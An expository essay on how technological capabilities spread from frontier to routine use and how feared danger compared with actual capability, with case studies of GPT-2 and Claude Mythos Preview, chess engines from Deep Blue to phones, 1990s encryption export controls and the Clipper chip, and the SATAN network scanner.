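# How AI capabilities spread from the frontier to routine use, and how feared danger compares with real capability

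## What it means for a capability to spread, and how its danger is judged

The diffusion of an AI capability is its spread from the few people who have it first to the many who use it later. Developers have sometimes tried to slow that spread because they thought a capability was dangerous. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that produces text by predicting the next word), but withheld the full version. Its researchers wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that they feared misuse, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. The company released the full model that November, after the feared harms had failed to appear, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), estimates that training GPT-2 cost about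 $43,000 in 2019, and that by January 2026 a slightly better model could be trained for about $73 in three hours on one machine.

On 7 April 2026 another company, Anthropic, also held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that only eleven partner organisations and some forty others would get to use it, so that they could repair their systems first. The newsletter article *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, from Understanding AI, describes Mythos Preview as the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer delayed general release for fear of disrupting society. It also judges that the fear about GPT-2 was overblown.

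The fear about Mythos Preview may also be overblown, or it may be better founded because the company has thousands of real flaws to show rather than some surprisingly fluent paragraphs. Judging between these views requires knowing who could access the capability and how good the evidence of danger was.

### Capabilities and the models that have them

A capability is a kind of task that an AI system can do, at a stated level of success and cost. In conversation, people tend to leave out the level of success and cost. For example, they might say that GPT-2 could write coherent text, but OpenAI found that it took a few tries to get a good sample. On topics that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable, and on technical subjects the model could do badly. A student willing to read ten drafts and keep the best can get a decent paragraph from such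 a model, but a company cannot use it to answer customers' letters with nobody checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped to produce, similarly defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions.

Fixing the level of success also makes clear what it means for a capability to become cheaper. Karpathy takes GPT-2's score on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests, and asks what it costs to reach that score today. OpenAI's original training run took 168 hours. By 5 February 2026, the best time on the *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* of Karpathy's nanochat project was 2.76 hours.

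A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019 but no longer is, although its capabilities have not changed. A rule that restricts "frontier models" therefore restricts different capabilities from one year to the next.

How people can use a model depends on whether its developer releases the weights, the numbers (or parameters) that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor them, refuse some requests and cut off their access. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and its users can more easily remove the safeguards, the refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

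Developers can give partial access to a model before, or instead of, making it public. In 2019 OpenAI used staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of a model over several months. Anthropic has widened access by type of user. Since October 2026, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access, with fewer blocks on hacking-related requests than the public gets.

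### Three events that "diffusion" runs together

A capability first appears when someone achieves a result for the first time. Other people then gain access, meaning they can obtain and afford the capability, whether or not they use it. Routine use in ordinary work or life comes later, if at all. Economists similarly distinguish invention, innovation and adoption. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its arrival somewhere else, so a figure for the lag means little unless that destination is specified.

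Drafting letters with AI is one example of how a capability spreads. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the model could already produce a page of coherent prose, and OpenAI listed AI writing assistants first among the likely benefits. Nine months later anyone could download the model, but doing something useful with it still took programming skill and a tolerance for bad drafts. For most people, access really began at the end of 2022 with ChatGPT, a chat service they could use just by typing. In February 2026, seven years after the GPT-2 announcement, Bengio and colleagues reported at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. Use was still uneven, with over half the population using AI in some countries but probably less than a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

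So the lag was nine months, nearly four years, or seven years so far, depending on which endpoint one chooses. The comparison is also a little unfair to the sceptics of 2019, because those 700 million people use AI for many things besides letters and have far more reliable models than GPT-2. The public quickly got a capability that half worked, and began using it routinely years later, after it had improved.

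The distinction between access and routine use matters a great deal when judging danger. An attack needs only one group with access, while protection often depends on routine use. For example, a tool that finds software flaws protects the public only once the people who maintain the software use it regularly and their customers install the repairs. A capability can therefore help attackers first even if defenders get it on the same day.

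### Kinds of evidence

There are roughly four kinds of evidence that a capability is dangerous. From weakest to strongest, they are demonstrations, benchmarks, uplift trials and recorded harm, ranked by how close each comes to the harm people worry about.

A demonstration shows that a system did something at least once, which is sometimes enough. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and the maintainers patched it. The flaw was real regardless of how often such searches succeed. But demonstrations are usually reported without the number of attempts. According to Understanding AI, the OpenBSD search took 1,000 runs and about $20,000 of computing. A reader who knows only about the flaw cannot tell how soon to expect another. The published examples may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had hand-picked the GPT-2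 samples they published, though they thought them fairly typical.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models, so it shows how often a model succeeds out of a known number of tasks. Other people can also repeat it, which is why *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats benchmarks as more robust than impressions formed by asking a model a few questions. But a test of "reasoning" or "hacking" may measure something else, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that a high score on such a test can be irrelevant or even misleading. Models may also have seen the questions in training. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduced safety to pass or fail and ignored severity, so a crude insult and a working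 piece of malware can each count as one failure.

Benchmarks also leave out the user. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, and if the researchers assign people to the two groups at random, they can credit the difference to the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such trials, which measure an effect on people, from benchmarks, which score a model's outputs. A model may do well alone while a novice using it does poorly, because the novice asks the wrong questions or cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore asks developers to publish separate scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

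Results from uplift trials have so far been hard to combine. In its survey of trials on weapons-related science, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists large gains for novices on computer-based tasks alongside a trial with no significant gain on its main outcome. Some of the trials had only a handful of participants, and finding no difference in such a small trial is very little evidence that there is none. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, describes further practical problems. The group without AI may still use it, because search engines now have it built in and participants can ask a chatbot at home. Volunteers with little at stake may also not try as hard as someone who badly wants the result. Some of these problems would hide a real effect and others could exaggerate one, so there is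 no simple correction. Each result is also specific to the model, task and participants in the trial, and models change quickly.

Recorded harm comes closest to showing directly how dangerous a capability is, but it has two large weaknesses. First, the record is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are is limited for most risks. A fraudulent email, for example, carries no record of which program wrote it. Second, the record lags behind, so it describes past models. An absence of recorded harm is especially hard to interpret. The capability may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, no one with bad intentions may have tried to use it yet, or someone may have used it without being noticed.

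The strongest evidence tends to arrive after the decision it could have informed. A developer choosing whether to release a model has demonstrations, benchmarks and perhaps a small trial, but no record of harm. Policymakers face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their measures may be useless or harmful, but if they wait for proof, the damage may come first. It would therefore be a mistake to ignore all evidence below the top of the ranking.

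### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People who agree on the facts about a model can still disagree about whether it is dangerous, because they may be judging different things: what the system can do; what an attacker could achieve with it, given the attacker's skills and the target's defences; the harm that occurred; or the harm that people expected. This expected harm, or perceived danger, appears in statements, forecasts, surveys and restrictions.

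The step from the system to the attacker is where most of the work lies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of a risk. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes the related point that a capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky through what somebody intends and does. Murray and colleagues build the rest of the path out of four factors:

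expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker each year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attack usually has several steps and fails if any one of them fails, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step. As an invented example, suppose 200 criminal groups each try an attack ten times a year. The attack has four steps, each of which works half the time, and a success does $1 million of damage. One attempt in sixteen succeeds, so the expected harm is $125 million a year. If every group then got a model that performed one of the steps perfectly, the model would score 100% on a benchmark for that step, and the expected harm would double to $250 million a year.

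But suppose the step had been the hard one, which only one attempt in fifty got past. Then the expected harm is $5 million a year without the model and again $250 million with it, fifty times as much. The model and its score are the same in both cases. The difference is whether the model removed the obstacle that had been holding attackers up, which can't be determined by testing the model alone. The example leaves out the less skilled attackers a model may draw in and the extra attempts it may allow, and defenders may also respond. Murray and colleagues lack data, so they get such numbers largely by asking experts, and the outputs are only as good as the experts' judgement. Still, two people who disagree about the harm can at least use the formula to find which number they disagree about.

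Mythos Preview illustrates the gap between feared danger and real capability. In one of Anthropic's tests, it built working attacks on part of the Firefox browser 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the previous best model. But Understanding AI notes that the test covered only one layer of the browser's defences, and the attacks would not have taken over a user's machine.

Expected harm is also hard to compare with recorded harm. If people fear a model, its developer withholds it, and no harm follows, the fear may have been groundless or withholding the model may have worked. GPT-2 is a better test than most because the full model did become public, so people could observe what followed. The comparison should also use the forecast the developer made, which press reports can exaggerate. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but that phrase does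 not appear in the company's announcement. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Exaggerated reports make a forecast look worse in hindsight than it was.

### Questions for each case

The same questions suit a chess program and a hacking model:

- What did people fear? A fear of "misuse" is too vague to check, while a fear of machine-written spam names a harm that one could go and look for.
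- Who feared it? Developers, governments, outside experts and newspapers know different things and have different reasons to speak up.
- What did anyone measure? It helps to know who ran the test as well as what kind it was. For Mythos Preview there are results from outside the company, in the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.
- How long did access take, and access for whom? Fifty vetted organisations, paying customers and anyone with a laptop are three different answers.
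- What do people use the method for now? Sometimes the main use is one that nobody argued about at the time.
- What harm came of it, and how hard did anyone look?

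## Chess programs: from a supercomputer to a phone

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in New York, the first time a computer had won a match against a reigning champion. Writing in Slate, Saletan (1997) put IBM's spending on the machine, the match and the prize money at around $5 million. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament against grandmasters. Chess programs and people share one rating scale, so this spread can be traced in more detail than most.

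### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess program of this kind has two main parts, search and evaluation. The search tries each legal move, each reply to it, each answer to that reply, and so on. The evaluation scores the positions where the search stops. The program then works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side picks its best move, and plays the move with the best result it can force.

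The difficulty is the number of positions. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve half-moves ahead (six by each player) means examining 35¹² positions, or more than three billion billion. A method called alpha-beta search avoids most of them. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. If it always tried the best move first, it would need to examine only about 2 × 35⁶ positions, or 3.7 billion.

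*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 30 general processors and 480 chips that did nothing but chess. The processors searched the upper part of the tree and the chips searched the last few levels. In longer searches during the match, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. The usually quoted speed of 200 million a second was typical only of quiet positions. A three-minute search covered every line to a depth of about twelve half-moves and followed forcing sequences further.

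Deep Blue's evaluation used over 8,000 features of a position, such as king safety and pawn structure, each with an adjustable weight. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in February 1996. IBM's team then more than doubled the number of chips, but according to Campbell and colleagues, they spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation, partly to fix weaknesses that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had exposed in test games. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 magazine article, attributed the machine's strength mainly to speed, which leaves out a good deal of chess knowledge built into the evaluation.

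### What people thought the win meant

In 1989 Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people, which he thought impossible. When asked for a date, he said 2010 or maybe never, according to Time's *KASPAROV*, a column about the 1996 match.

Saletan sorted the reactions to the 1997 match into twenty kinds. The crudest and most common was that computers were conquering humanity, and Newsweek called the match "The Brain's Last Stand" on its cover. Others replied that Deep Blue was a fancy calculator. After the machine's single win in 1996, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had told The Spokesman-Review, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." This habit of no longer counting a task as intelligent once a machine can do it is often called the "AI effect".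 Some were hopeful, including Arquilla (1997), who expected in *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov* that computers would spur human creativity.

Much of the argument was about the second game, which Deep Blue won in a closed position with little scope for tactics. An essay in the Washington Examiner described this as humanlike play, and Kasparov suggested that a human had secretly helped. But Saletan describes a printout of the machine's calculations, which showed that it chose a quiet pawn move over a tempting queen move because the pawn move led to better positions later. A deep enough search can apparently produce moves that a strong player attributes to judgement.

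Kasparov's 1989 claim was at least specific enough to check, and it was wrong. Deep Blue's chips generated chess moves and its 8,000 features described chess positions, so it could not read a book, and none of the work on it carried over to literature. Hardly anyone in Saletan's collection asked what would happen to chess once such programs were cheap.

### The path to ordinary hardware

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, calculated in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) that a newer chip could search about 30 million positions a second. He wrote that such a chip might let a desktop computer or even a laptop defeat the world champion. A desktop computer did later defeat the world champion, but it did so without a chess chip.

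| Year | Program and hardware | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Deep Thought, special chips | about 700,000 | First machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, 480 chess chips | 126 million on average | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz 10, server with two standard processors | about 9.5 million | Beat Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4, mobile phone | under 20,000 | Won a tournament with 9½ out of 10 |
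| 2021 | Stockfish 8, good home computer | about 71 million | Speed test only |

A good home computer in 2021 searched fewer positions per second than Deep Blue did in 1997, but played far better. These speeds are only a rough guide to the computing involved, because programs do different amounts of work on each position.

The 2006 match in Bonn settled the matter for most chess players, although the score slightly overstates the machine's advantage. Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, recalls that Kramnik, then world champion, had practised against the program for months and put his chances at 40–50%. In the second game he overlooked a mate in one in a position that was heading for a draw, but he lost the last game without a comparable blunder. The program ran on standard hardware, which ChessBase (2006) reports was kept in a closed lift behind the stage so that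 the noise of its fans would not disturb him. Commentators no longer wrote about the brain's last stand, and The Washington Times (2006) thought humanity had already resigned itself to the machines' advantage.

In August 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on an HTC phone with a 528 MHz processor, won nine games and drew one at the Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page by the makers of the program's chess engine (the part that chooses moves), gives this as a performance of 2938 on the Elo scale, higher than Kasparov's best rating. On that scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75%. The comparison with Kasparov is weak, because the phone's opponents had an average rating of only about 2430 and, when a score is nearly perfect, a single result changes the calculated performance a lot. One more draw in place of a win would have lowered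 it to about 2810. But the phone finished ahead of several grandmasters, and ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) offered the previous version for €49.99.

Stockfish, now among the strongest chess programs, is free. The largest recent change in such programs is in how they evaluate positions. Deep Blue's team chose the features to evaluate by hand, while AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero use neural networks that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. Stockfish added a neural network in version 12, in 2020.

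Neural networks also made programs strong at Go, an older board game with far more possible moves than chess, in which programs had long been weak. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A few years later, players could download KataGo, a free program stronger than any human, and study with it at home.

### Faster computers or better programs

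Both computers and chess programs improved between Deep Blue and the phone. One way to separate their effects is to run a modern program at the speed of an old computer. Hippke did this with Stockfish 8 in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), limiting how many positions it could search. It played thousands of games against slower copies of itself and against older programs, and Hippke worked out which year's computers could have supported each speed. Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him.

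Hippke later revised that date to 1997. The first estimate relied on a general measure of processor speed, while Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used Stockfish's measured speed on old machines. The PC programs of the time reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, so better programming could have brought the capability to home computers roughly nine years earlier. These dates are uncertain because Hippke allows an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to the years before 2000.

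The same test shows that a good program needs to search relatively few positions. Stockfish 8 had a rating of 2802 when it searched 68,000 positions per move and 2977 when it searched 137,000. Kasparov's rating of about 2860 lies between the two. Deep Blue searched some 23 billion positions in three minutes, roughly 200,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 would need for Kasparov's rating. This comparison is approximate because Stockfish's ratings come from games against other programs, but an error of a hundred points would barely affect a ratio that large.

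Most of the saving comes from ignoring bad moves. In *Some fun with Komodo 8*, a hobbyist's test on a chess forum, the 2002 program Shredder 6 searched an average of 2.3 million positions to reach a depth of ten half-moves, while Komodo 8, from 2014, searched 64,000. Deep Blue's designers considered some early methods for discarding moves but found too little evidence to justify building them into the chips.

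The reverse test runs an old program on new hardware. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tried this after a grandmaster claimed that ten years of progress had come entirely from faster computers. He ran Komodo 8 on a phone against a leading 2006 program on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. The phone won 5–1. Six games is a very small sample, and Silver was writing for the company that sold Komodo, but the phone should have lost badly if the grandmaster had been right.

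Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) estimates how much of the progress in computer chess from 2013 to 2021 came from faster hardware and how much from better programs. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, good home processors became about eight times as fast, which raised the old version's rating by 189 points. The rating gap between the two versions was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Dividing 189 by each gap, Hippke attributes 30–50% of the progress to hardware and the other 50–70% to better programs.

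This probably understates the programs' contribution. Both gaps are between versions running on equal hardware, so they measure the gain from programming alone. Adding the 189 points from faster processors to each gap gives a total of 568 or 820 points, of which programming accounts for between two thirds and three quarters. Hippke tested only fast games, and the shares might differ in slow ones.

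No single percentage holds for the whole history, however, because extra speed helps a program less when it is already fast. Faster hardware mattered a great deal in the 1980s and 1990s but matters much less to a chess player today. When Hippke halved the computing for Stockfish 8 at its full speed, the program lost 14 points, while one halving at the slow end lost it 335. In the rating list from SSDF (2020), the Swedish Chess Computer Association, Stockfish 9 also scored only 40 points more on a newer and faster PC than on an old one, hardly more than the margin of error.

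The two causes also overlap, because programmers test a change to an engine by having it play thousands of quick games, which takes a lot of cheap computing. Stockfish 8 could have run on a 1997 PC, but programmers at the time would have struggled to develop it.

### What became of chess

Players began using the programs as training partners. Kramnik said before the Bonn match that Deep Fritz "gave me new insights into certain positions" and that it played more extravagantly than any human could. By 2009 ChessBase was selling a similar training program for pocket devices, with lessons on openings and endgames. This is close to what Arquilla had hoped for in 1997.

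People also kept playing each other. ChessBase, which published Friedel's article, now advertises access to six billion games from the free website Lichess. That figure counts games rather than players, and it doesn't show whether chess programs helped or whether the internet would have had the same effect without them. But so many games are hard to reconcile with the idea that a game becomes pointless once machines play it better.

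The harm that chess programs did bring was cheating. In 1997 Kasparov worried that a strong human might be helping the machine, but within about a decade the sensible worry was that a machine might be helping the human. A player with a phone in the toilet can get better advice than any grandmaster could give, and one or two good hints may decide a high-level game. Organisers have caught players doing this, and online, where nobody watches the board, chess websites close accounts whose moves match an engine's too closely. The known cases undercount the cheating, because a move looks the same whether a person or an engine found it. Tournaments have mostly kept programs from competing as players. ChessBase described the Mercosur Cup in 2009 as one of the few that still let a computer compete.

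### Why it was an easy case

Saletan noted in 1997 that chess suits computers because it has 64 squares, clear rules and one goal. A program can simulate the whole activity, and the result of each game is clear. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, points out that designers measured success by whether their machines beat the best human players, so they had to forecast the machines' skill on the human rating scale. Chess programs were tested by playing chess, whereas a benchmark score in most fields needs some argument to connect it with the real task.

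Chess programs were also quick and safe to test. Hippke ran a thousand games overnight, and a losing program did no damage. Someone who bought Pocket Fritz could use it that evening without needing a licence, a change to their employer's procedures or anyone's approval. Chess federations could keep engines out of tournaments, but they had no authority over what players used at home.

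## Strong encryption and the SATAN network scanner in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States controlled the export of strong encryption under the same laws as rocket launchers. Strong encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1995, security officials also pleaded with two programmers not to release SATAN to the public. SATAN was a program that checked computers on a network for known weaknesses. Web browsers now encrypt most of what they send, and companies routinely scan their own networks.

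### Why a 40-bit key was weak

An encryption key is a number, and each extra bit of length doubles how many keys are possible. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message and knows no shortcut can try one key after another until readable text appears, which on average means trying half of them. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, so the average search takes about 550 billion tries.

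Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, worked out how long it would take to find a 40-bit key by trial and error with equipment on sale in late 1995. A card-mounted programmable chip costing about $400 could test 30 million keys a second. At that speed, the 550 billion tries needed on average would take about five hours. Two French students had already found a 40-bit key used by the Netscape browser in a few days, at no cost, by running their search on idle school computers.

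| Key length | Possible keys | Average search, $10,000 of programmable chips | Average search, $10 million of custom chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 minutes | 0.005 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 1.5 years | 6 minutes |
| 75 bits | 3.8 × 10²² | about 800,000 years | 6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 7 × 10²¹ years | about 5 × 10¹⁶ years |

Blaze and colleagues give the times for 40-bit and 56-bit keys and the six years for 75-bit keys. The other times follow from the same speeds. Because computers kept getting faster, Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. They pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key. Companies sold weak encryption largely because of the export rules.

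### Encryption as a munition

Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but they needed a licence from the State Department to export it or to offer free encryption software for download (Blaze, 2011, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*). The government generally allowed exports of mass-market software only with 40-bit keys. Blaze recalls that the threat of losing foreign sales was enough to keep companies from building strong encryption into their products at all.

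The U.S. government feared that encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep secrets from the United States, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide their communications. A State Department official described these fears in a statement quoted in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

People who published encryption programs risked prosecution. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, came under criminal investigation for publishing encryption software on the internet. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, the CERT Coordination Center, a government-affiliated team that collected reports of break-ins, was encouraging sites to send those reports by encrypted email, and PGP was one of the two systems it supported.

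Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that even the academic paper about it required a licence, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. The rules that followed exempted a program printed on paper but covered the same program on a floppy disk. In May 1999, two of the three appeal judges held that these rules violated the right to free speech because they gave officials unlimited discretion over who could publish. The court withdrew the ruling later that year, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

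### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would give telephones and other devices strong encryption, with an 80-bit key, and manufacturers could export it freely. In exchange, the government could decrypt any conversation.

Before two Clipper devices began a conversation, they exchanged an extra block of data containing the conversation's key, encrypted with a second key belonging to the chip. Two agencies each held one share of the second key, and neither share was useful alone. Police with a lawful wiretap would obtain both shares, combine them, decrypt the conversation key and listen.

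To enforce this, a chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid block. In 1994 Blaze, who then worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that the chip checked validity using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could find by trial and error a false block that the receiving chip accepted but that was useless to the police, and so have strong encryption without the government's way in.

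The government replied in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the search took 28 minutes, too long for a telephone call, and that the flaw did not expose anyone's conversations to eavesdroppers. Both points were fair, but the government added that anyone trying to evade the police would more likely use a device without the government's key. Critics had argued much the same from the start, since criminals had no reason to choose a system the police could read.

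Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, because a growing store of keys would have attracted thieves. The chip also made encryption expensive just as ordinary software was making it almost free. AT&T, the only company to bring out a full product, sold its Clipper telephone device for over $1,000, and the government had to promise to buy many of them.

### The end of the controls, and the fears in hindsight

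The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government customers, usually after a technical review, and also let them export retail products to governments. Programmers could put open source code online if they notified the department. Embargoes on seven countries remained. Export rules for software came up again in June 2026, in a directive on Anthropic's models.

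Every major browser now includes strong encryption and uses it automatically. NIST, which defended Clipper in 1994, now has a banner on its website advising visitors to share sensitive information only on secure sites.

Whether the government's fears came true depends on the year examined. According to the American courts' yearly wiretap figures, investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases in 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze concluded in 2011 that the worst fears had not come true. The figures for 2015 still supported this view. According to The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016), investigators encountered encryption in seven state wiretaps and six federal ones that year.

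In 2025, by contrast, judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps, according to the U.S. Courts. Investigators met encryption in 525 of them and could not decrypt it in 486, or about 28% of all authorised wiretaps. This is probably because popular messaging services began encrypting by default, as WhatsApp did in 2016. Criminals no longer had to choose encryption or know how it worked. Officials in 1993 had worried about encryption built into every telephone, so they were roughly right about how the problem would arise, but it took about twenty years.

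These figures do not show how many crimes went unsolved. Blaze argues that investigators can often get the same messages from the computers at either end, where they have to be unscrambled for people to read. The counting is also uneven, since a study quoted in JD Supra's *Warranted Wiretapping* found that each county prosecutor may interpret the reporting form differently. Police may also not request wiretaps they expect to be unreadable, which would hide part of the problem. The wiretap total has fallen by more than half from the 4,148 that Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping* gives for 2015, though nobody has shown that encryption is the cause. The loss to intelligence agencies is even harder to judge, because the courts' figures leave out the agencies' warrantless interception.

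The dispute over police access therefore continues. It intensified after the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015, when the FBI tried to force Apple to help unlock an attacker's phone. Police argue that a judge's warrant should let them read a suspect's messages. Their opponents reply that thieves and foreign spies would also target any means of access created for the police, as they would have targeted Clipper's store of keys. The case for police access is stronger than it was in 2011, but the new wiretap figures don't show that such access can be kept safe from thieves and spies.

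### What SATAN did, and what people expected

Dan Farmer, an American security specialist, and Wietse Venema, a programmer in the Netherlands, wrote SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. A user entered the address of a computer or network, and SATAN identified the services running on each machine, checked them against known weaknesses and displayed the results in a web browser. The magazine editor Erickson pointed out in *Call Me Irresponsible* (1995) that it did not break into anything.

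The weaknesses were not new either. *SATAN*, a summary on a mailing list for system administrators, explained that the program checked nothing that was difficult to check by hand. Its advantage was checking many computers at once. Similar tools existed, but companies sold most of them to a limited market of corporate and government administrators. SATAN was free, and its browser interface made it easier to use.

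Mike Higgins, who led the Defense Department's computer security team, compared releasing SATAN to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old" in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995). The security consultant Donn Parker compared it to rocket launchers and thought the internet might soon be "completely wrecked", according to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026). Farmer also expected damage, telling the Los Angeles Times that "a great number of systems will get hammered" and that this would make administrators race to repair them. He and Parker disagreed mainly about whether the damage would be worth it.

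Higgins and others asked for a release limited to responsible experts. SATAN's authors used a kind of staged release. *Satan-where to find it*, another mailing-list summary, lists a first version for selected experts on 24 February 1995, a test version for major sites on 15 March and the public release on 5 April. Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, fired him shortly before the public release. The Los Angeles Times' *SATAN Should Deliver a Helluva Birthday* (1995) reports that CERT and other organisations spent the final week publishing instructions for closing the holes that SATAN looked for.

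### What followed the release

More than 10,000 people downloaded SATAN within a few weeks, and nothing dramatic happened. A month after the release, Parker conceded that his predictions had not yet come true. By then Farmer had a new job at Sun Microsystems, on the condition that he not work on SATAN during company time.

SATAN was also a poor tool for intruders. Five days after its release, Ley (1995) joked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, a message to a security list, that the internet had survived the hordes, and noted that the program needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot for the time. An administrator quoted in *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection by the program's creators, said that a scan showed up "like a rock concert" in the target's records.

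CERT's yearly count of reported incidents is the closest available measure of SATAN's effect. The count rose by 75% from 1993 to 1994 but by only 3%, from 2,341 to 2,412, in 1995, the year SATAN was released. CERT attributed the slowdown partly to sites handling more incidents themselves, newer response teams receiving some of the reports, and its own staff getting better at recognising when several reports belonged to one large incident, so the slowdown does not show that SATAN made anyone safer.

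Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, reclassified 4,299 incidents from CERT's records for 1989 to 1995. By his count, incidents fell slightly from 1994 to 1995, after yearly rises of 41% to 62%. The records mentioned scanning tools in only 2.6% of incidents. That understates their use, because just 18% of the records named any tool, and victims often can't tell how an intruder found the weakness. The data also end less than nine months after SATAN's release, in the same month that CERT Coordination Center's *Widespread Attacks on Internet Sites* (1995) warned of a new wave of intrusions. A modest effect in either direction could easily be missing from these figures, but they would have shown it if the internet had been wrecked.

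### Farmer's survey of web sites

Farmer had predicted that SATAN would scare administrators into fixing their systems. In November and December 1996 he used it, along with some simple extra tests, to examine about 2,200 computers (Farmer 1996, *Shall We Dust Moscow?*). He chose prominent web sites, mostly from the directory Yahoo, and added a group of random internet computers for comparison. He didn't ask permission because he expected few owners to agree and thought some would fix their systems before he could look.

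Farmer's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1996) sorts weaknesses into two grades. A serious weakness could let an intruder break into a computer by typing a few commands or running a well-known program. A lesser weakness could cause damage or help with a break-in, or it suggested a serious weakness that Farmer had not confirmed.

| Kind of site | Computers | Serious weakness | Lesser weakness only | Either |
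|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 660 | 35.6% | 32.7% | 68.3% |
| Credit unions | 274 | 20.4% | 30.7% | 51.1% |
| US federal sites | 47 | 38.3% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Newspapers | 312 | 38.8% | 30.8% | 69.6% |
| Sex sites | 451 | 25.5% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
| All chosen sites | 1,734 | 31.1% | 33.9% | 64.9% |
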